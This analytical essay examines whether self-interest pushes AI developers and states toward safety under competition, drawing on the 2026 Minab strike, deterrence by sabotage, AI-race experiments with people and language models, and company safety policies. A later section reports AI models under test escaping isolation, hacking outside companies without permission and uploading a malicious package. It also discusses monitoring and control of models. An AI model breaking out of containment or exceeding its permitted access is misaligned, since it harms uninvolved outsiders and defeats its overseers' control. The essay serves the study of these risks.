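On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The research group Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

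In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. The system combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

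Whether AI contributed to the strike on the school is disputed. Albergotti (2026) reported in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The site had probably been on a target list for years as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed it.

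Later reports describe warnings that nobody acted on. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their information was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) notes that these alerts were built into the software the military uses to develop targets.

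These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, software flagged the information as old, and commanders chose to ignore the warning. It is unclear how much the pace AI made possible contributed to that choice. O'Connor cites media reports in which US officials also blamed over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Nobody has reported that an AI system acted against its operators' wishes, so none of these accounts describes a loss of control. Alignment that only made the AI more obedient might have changed nothing. The people killed were outsiders, so almost all of the damage was external harm. The United States did have some selfish reasons to avoid the strike, which wasted a missile and led to condemnation abroad and demands for answers from Congress. But it lost far less than the families in Minab did.

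Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent harm to civilians, and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat that error faster. An army has a selfish interest in accurate targeting, but it loses more by missing an enemy base than by hitting both the base and something else.

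The strike is relevant to loss of control only in that commanders reportedly overrode alerts because they were in a hurry. They may do the same when an alert concerns the AI itself, and monitoring can't keep a dangerous AI system in check unless somebody responds to the alerts.

The aftermath also resembles the pattern that Sagan found in the nuclear forces. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. They added that Central Command, which ran the war, had "locked down" interviews that might have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Even if that is true, American forces continued to strike Iran for months without knowing everything investigators had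 learned.

### Could the threat of sabotage make developers careful?

Military pressure could also strengthen the incentive to keep AI under control, if rivals threatened to stop a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence may dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and may expose them to disaster if it loses control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished.

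Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they could use cyberattacks against the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that such attacks are already easy enough for the threat of them to deter a bid for dominance. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and would still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

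The threat gives a developer a new selfish reason to be careful, because an unsafe project invites an attack. Suppose that a disaster would cost the rival 100, that living under the developer's superintelligence would cost it 5, and that sabotage would always work but would cost it 10, including any retaliation. If the project has a 20% chance of losing control, the rival's average loss from letting it finish is

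20% × 100 + 80% × 5 = 24.

Sabotage is then worthwhile for the rival. But if the developer can show that the risk is only 2%, the average loss falls to 6.9 and the rival is better off leaving the project alone.

But if the rival would lose 50 by living under the developer's superintelligence, its average loss is 60 at a 20% risk and 51 at a 2% risk. It would lose 50 even if the project were perfectly safe, so no amount of safety would prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage therefore gives states a reason to invest in safety mainly when they fear each other's accidents more than each other's success. Bitter enemies would also have to show that they were not trying to dominate each other, which is much harder than showing that a project is safe.

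The developer can also avoid sabotage by hiding the project. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. A state can make the attack likely to fail by fortifying or concealing its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through transparency and shared technology. Transparency undermines concealment, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is safe also learns where it is and perhaps how to disable it. Governments that choose concealment lose outside scrutiny, as the Soviet programme did at Sverdlovsk.

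Hendrycks and colleagues try to make openness the safer choice. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually carry these out on site and report only whether a project followed the rules. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They would build the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about inspections because, like Katzke and Futerman, they expect that inspectors could not tell military AI from civilian AI without learning a state's secrets.

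Other critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and each side in the Cold War threatened to retaliate only after one. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, based on its judgement of how close a rival was to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed that most AI companies are easy to spy on, since access to their staff's phones or workplace messages would be enough. That may be true of companies today, but a government that expected sabotage would presumably improve its security.

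Sabotage could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. If hackers secretly corrupt a rival's training data to make its AI less capable, they may also make it less aligned, without either side knowing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps conceal an attack. For the same reason, a developer might blame its own safety failures on sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival. It might also rush to restart a damaged system because it feared another attack.

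## What do people and AI models choose in experimental races?

In the formal models, players work out their best response to a rival. Real officials and executives may instead act out of habit or fear, or imitate others. Researchers have therefore put volunteers, and more recently AI models, into simplified AI races to see how careful they are.

### The model behind the experiment

The main experiment builds on a race from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Virtual developers compete in pairs. A careless developer saves the cost of precautions and moves faster, but risks a disaster in which it alone loses everything it has earned. Developers copy those who earn more, so the more profitable behaviour spreads.

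Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough for the final prize to outweigh any earnings along the way. Two careful developers get half a prize each in the time they take to finish. Without the risk of disaster, a careless developer would average 1.5 prizes in that time against a careful rival, because it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, and 0.75 against a careless one. A 60% risk of disaster lowers these figures to 0.6 and 0.3. A careful developer with a careless rival gets nothing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

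Two careful developers earn more than two careless ones if the risk is above 33%, but carelessness still spreads at any risk below 78%. With five competitors instead of two, that threshold rises to 94%, because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the others.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into an online game. They paired strangers and asked each to play a company in a technology race, and 340 people completed the experiment. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and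 the safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race but did not affect the rival's earnings.

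The table shows the average earnings, in units, of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum of 10%, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a stag hunt. If a player had to choose once for the whole race, it should play safe at 60% only if it was at least 68% sure that its rival would too, while at 90% it would need to be only 3% sure. Players who reasoned this way would be far more careful at 90% than at 60%.

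However, players could change their choice every round, which gave them a strong incentive to play unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win. Even at the highest risk level, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised average earnings from 59 units to 99.

### People hardly responded to the size of the risk

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded their predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Preregistered tests like these deserve extra weight because researchers can't pick them afterwards for their interesting results.

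Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the two levels is unlikely to be much more than six percentage points. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked participants to choose among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

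The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played unsafely 64% of the time, so raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% reduced unsafe play by only about eight percentage points. This effect is uncertain, because the groups took part at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 43% of the 90% group and 23% of the 60% group. The effect is no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

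### Did players copy their rivals or fear falling behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they chose it after seeing the data. Such findings are useful as leads, but testing twenty nonexistent effects at the usual 5% significance threshold produces one false positive on average.

Players tended to copy their rivals, which was the clearest pattern in the results. In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6). A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time. The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more careless than others throughout. There the coefficient is 0.28, narrowly missing statistical significance, and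 the same player would be unsafe 57% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the fullest regression, being one step behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players chose safely. After a round in which the player chose unsafely and the rival chose safely, being behind is associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices. In a simpler regression, being behind is also associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices overall.

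Careless players get ahead because they are careless, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Such a tendency would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the laggard keeps racing even when the leader slows down, but the experiment is weak evidence for the model.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 player records per model. The team compared the models' first five rounds with the human players' first five.

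| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Some models responded to risk much more strongly than people did, and others hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, so its average of 33% doesn't reflect its behavior at either level. The Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe every time at 10% and 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano was unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time whatever the risk.

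People also differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into just three. A government that simulated a race with copies of one model might therefore see much less variety than real opponents would show.

Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no effect on their play. A model's choice in such a game may therefore depend more on the prompt writer's instructions than on any settled preference for safety.

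The tests with larger groups didn't clearly support Han and colleagues' prediction that more competitors would make carelessness harder to stop. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game. More capable models may do better, but the researchers did not run this test on them.

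### AI models as advisers in a crisis

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models as advisers in more realistic situations. GPT-5.1 turned entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of a standard game. The models recommended an action for each side without knowing what the other side would do.

In one scenario, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

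Across 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios, not all of them about races, the models recommended cooperation to both sides 47% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. A purely selfish adviser would never recommend cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so Claude's high rate is not evidence that self-interest produces restraint.

The game of chicken is closer to a race in which disaster is worse than defeat. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each most wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In these scenarios, both sides chose the cautious action 77% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the best joint outcome in only 8% of the prisoner's dilemmas but in 87% of the games of chicken. This is consistent with the racing models, in which a player that fears disaster more than defeat takes more care. But the two games had different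 stories as well as different payoffs, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from fear of disaster.

The wording also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish action about 91% of the time. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points.

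Promises were less reliable. In chicken, some models decided to drive straight after hearing that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages and to 38% when they could sign contracts. Assurances of restraint can therefore be dangerous if each side sees the other's caution as an opportunity.

### What happens when everyone shares the loss?

None of these experiments lets one careless player ruin everyone, but experiments on climate change come closer. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each and asked them to contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If a group failed to raise €120, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

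People did respond to the size of this risk. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20. If nobody paid, each student kept on average €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%, so only the highest risk made cooperation clearly worthwhile. Even at 90% risk, half the groups failed, although nobody could win by beating the others.

Uncertainty about where a danger begins can make cooperation harder still. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups to contribute enough to stay clear of a catastrophic threshold. Groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was, even if they were uncertain how much damage crossing it would cause. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was.

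A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten players €15, and each unit of prevention costs €1. If the players know they are one unit short, a player gains €14 by supplying it. But if the number of units required is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100, one more unit lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for it and €1.50 to the group, so each player would rather leave the cost to others, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If research narrowed the range to ten units, one more unit would be worth €1.50 to the player who pays for it. That is more than the €1 it costs, so even selfish players would have a reason to contribute. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line between small and large uncertainty.

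This result is discouraging for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control. It suggests that evidence about where the danger begins may encourage cooperation more than further warnings about how bad a disaster would be. The analogy is imperfect because a developer that holds back in an AI race may also lose to a rival.

Han and colleagues extended their race model so that an accident can also destroy a careful rival's earnings. In a short race, this changes almost nothing, because a careful developer that loses the prize has little left to lose. In a long race, it makes carelessness more attractive. With the model's standard payoffs and no monitoring, developers that copy their rivals' caution prevail over careless ones once the risk of disaster exceeds 25% if disasters affect only the developer that causes them, or 50% if they are fully shared. Sharing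 disasters reduces the reward for caution without penalizing carelessness any further. As in Tan's model, harm to others gives a selfish player no reason to slow down.

### From anonymous pairs to hostile states

The race experiment resembles a contest between companies more than one between states. A player who has earned 18 units during the rounds ends with 118 after a safe victory, 18 after a defeat and zero after a setback. Compared with a safe victory, the player loses 100 units in a defeat and 118 in a setback, so the enmity is 100/118, or about 0.85. A state that counts its citizens' lives might have an enmity of 0.05. Players in the experiment relied heavily on unsafe development, which is roughly what the models predict when a setback is only slightly worse than defeat. This does not show that such a state would be equally careless.

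The small stakes make the results harder to interpret. Someone playing for £2 may gamble out of curiosity or boredom, while a government has advisers and months to think. But governments may face pressures that the volunteers did not, such as fear of invasion or hatred of the rival. The players were anonymous, had no history with each other, and could not negotiate or threaten, but they saw each other's choices after every round. Hostile states can bargain at length and hide what they build. They might therefore be less likely than the players to copy a rival's last move, or they might copy moves they wrongly believe the rival has made.

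A more basic problem is that the setback was private, so players who lost the race were safe from it. If the disaster were shared, a reckless winner could still ruin the loser.

A better test would increase the loss from disaster as well as imposing it on both players. For players to have an enmity of 0.05, a setback would have to leave them about £38 in debt. Researchers could give each volunteer £40 at the start and take it from both if either causes a setback.

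## How have AI companies and governments behaved under competition?

AI companies and governments have far more at stake than volunteers playing for £2, so their conduct is more direct evidence of how self-interest works in a race, though it is harder to interpret. A company may add a safeguard because it fears losing control of its own system, or because it wants to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers. It may drop one in response to a rival, or because it thinks the danger is small. Events in 2025 and 2026 help a little in separating these motives. The leading companies wrote down what they would do if a rival was less careful, and several of their models broke into other companies' computers.

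### May a company lower its safeguards if a rival has none?

The leading AI companies publish safety policies that tie their precautions to what their models can do. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its security before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all make some allowance for rivals that don't take the same precautions.

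In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The original framework of December 2023 had ruled out releasing any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the new clause drew criticism.

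OpenAI could keep its promise to stay more protective than a rival while accepting much more risk. Suppose it would normally hold the risk from a model to 5%, and a rival releases a similar model with a 20% risk. OpenAI could let its own risk rise to 19% without breaking the promise. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

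Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic changed course with a rewritten policy that separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that unilateral commitments made little sense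 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is vaguer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. The February 2025 version also said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did. The overview of the April 2026 version omits that sentence, but the framework still allows a comparison with rivals. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, Google DeepMind may consider whether similar public models have few safeguards, because then "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

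| Company and date of policy | Allowance for less careful rivals | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of capability | It must stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | It promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if every close rival is demonstrably safe |
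| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | It may treat the added risk of misuse as low if similar models have few safeguards | The comparison is missing from its criteria for releasing models that could automate AI research |

Comparing a model's danger with what is already available makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can get instructions from one company's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help. But the risk of an accident grows with each dangerous system. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of escaping control and a company's own system has a separate 10% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. Holding back would lower it to 10%, so the company's own system adds nine percentage points, compared with ten if the rival did not exist. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference, since it lists rivals' models as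 a consideration for misuse but not for models that could automate AI research. But it lets the company match other developers' security in both cases. OpenAI's clause applies to every category it tracks, including AI that improves itself.

### The case that Anthropic's promises leave out

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, though the delay would last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic would then delay as long as necessary to match them.

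The first promise resembles the caution of a developer far ahead of its rivals in the formal models, and the second resembles the caution of a stag hunt player who trusts the others. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation in which most of the models predict the greatest danger.

The omission may already matter. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research is plausibly a major cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may count a doubling that it only expects, and on 10 November 2026 it announced in its amended securities filing that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models. A week later the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second only to Anthropic's. With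 a rival that close, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, so its promise to use a lead for safety probably does not bind it.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when neither promise applied, and its current policy commits it to "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. That leaves the decision to managers, who will be under the most competitive pressure when they have to make it.

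All these allowances show companies responding to rivals, but they are much weaker evidence of how much weight a company gives to its own loss. Anthropic explains its change by the risk to the world, but a purely selfish company could have written the same text, because restraint would also do less to protect the company itself if a careless rival could ruin everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of the companies, found that their frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

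### When the models broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down to reveal their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

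Other companies soon reported similar failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September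 that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

The developers failed to control their models in these incidents, but they had not fully lost control, because they could still stop the models once they knew what was happening. The harm fell largely on outsiders, who had not agreed to take part in the tests and gained nothing from them. OpenAI was also harmed directly, because its models broke into the company's own infrastructure. For the other companies, the known damage was mostly to outsiders, but it could still hurt the companies through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

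The break-ins also fit an old worry about competition in a less obvious way. The developers were testing how dangerous their models were, which is a form of safety investment. But testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous if the developer spends too little on containing the test.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI delayed some of its own work after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.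 OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It slowed work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready, as its own framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

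The company also began monitoring its models much more closely. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. An hour may still be long enough for a model that can attack many systems by itself to do damage.

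OpenAI's slowdown is some of the best evidence that a company will accept delay to keep control of its AI while its rivals keep going. OpenAI did not justify the slowdown by promising that others would slow down too, and its announcement of 18 August did not complain about rivals' safeguards. Its own systems had just been compromised, so self-protection is a plausible motive.

A company that cared only about its reputation or the courts might have spent the same two weeks on the same repairs. OpenAI had embarrassed itself and harmed another company. It also faced emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union, and in May it had published a separate framework to show how its practices, including those on loss of control, align with them. To tell these motives apart, we would need to see how OpenAI reacts to a dangerous fault that nobody outside the company knows about.

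OpenAI's conduct before the incident is less reassuring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If both accounts are right, OpenAI always had a selfish reason to be careful but acted on it only after the damage made the danger hard to deny.

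The slowdown was also temporary. It gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards, but by mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model could take over the hardest simulated company network the institute had built.

### How much do companies spend on safety?

OpenAI's most concrete figure for what its new precautions require is for monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run, though this varies widely between kinds of work. The share of the company's total computing power would be smaller. If running the monitored models took a tenth of the total, monitoring would take about 2%. Constantin's description of monitoring as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine" therefore overstates it.

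OpenAI had made a much more expensive promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to people familiar with its work. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. A company can promise computing power to a safety project before its other teams need the chips, then quietly withhold it when they do.

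Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even an undisputed headcount might be misleading, because an engineer who makes a coding agent more obedient contributes to both safety and sales.

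These figures cannot show how OpenAI, let alone the industry, divides its resources between safety and speed. How much a company gives up when the two conflict may be a better measure than the overall share it spends on safety. In August 2026, OpenAI's sacrifices included two weeks of training and a delay of unknown length to its largest run.

### Calls to slow down together

By September 2026, according to Basu, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, supports a version of the idea. Its policy paper on cyber defence backs "pacing the frontier" through collective action by the leading companies, along with government measures that "shift incentives" and help the companies monitor one another. OpenAI promised to publish concrete proposals later.

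Anthropic declines to bind itself unilaterally and OpenAI asks governments to change everyone's incentives, so both are looking for a rule that would also hold back their rivals. The stag-hunt models would predict this from companies that fear a disaster but don't want to slow down alone. However, a company can also take such a position insincerely, winning credit for supporting a collective slowdown while counting on others to block it.

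Not every competitor wanted a slowdown. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A company that sees China as the main danger has little reason to support a slowdown that binds only American laboratories.

On 29 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. This implies that public shareholders might make caution harder. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want a return too. Anthropic had warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose such dangers, so the warning is weak evidence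 of how much the danger influences Anthropic's decisions.

### The White House accord

On the same day, 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, which fills a single page apart from the signatures, the companies commit themselves to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

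- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports

The first layer deals directly with what had gone wrong over the summer. The other three address a weakness in the argument from self-interest, which is that the people who run a project may hide its faults from those who would bear the loss. A director who learns of a dangerous fault can at least weigh it against the company's future.

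The accord carries no penalties and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law, but Trump has resisted new safety rules, so this was not a strong threat. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In Gan's model of competing companies, a safety requirement without a rule on speed removes only part of the danger. The lack of a speed limit also made the accord easy to sign. A company that planned to race had little to lose by promising audits, particularly if its competitors promised the same, so the signatures are very weak evidence of which companies fear losing control.

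Reputation was part of the appeal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry and benefits if the public trusts AI enough to keep buying it. The government had already shown a preference for private arrangements in August, when the leading companies agreed to let officials review their most advanced models under a voluntary framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, which makes it hard for customers or competitors to tell whether anyone is following it.

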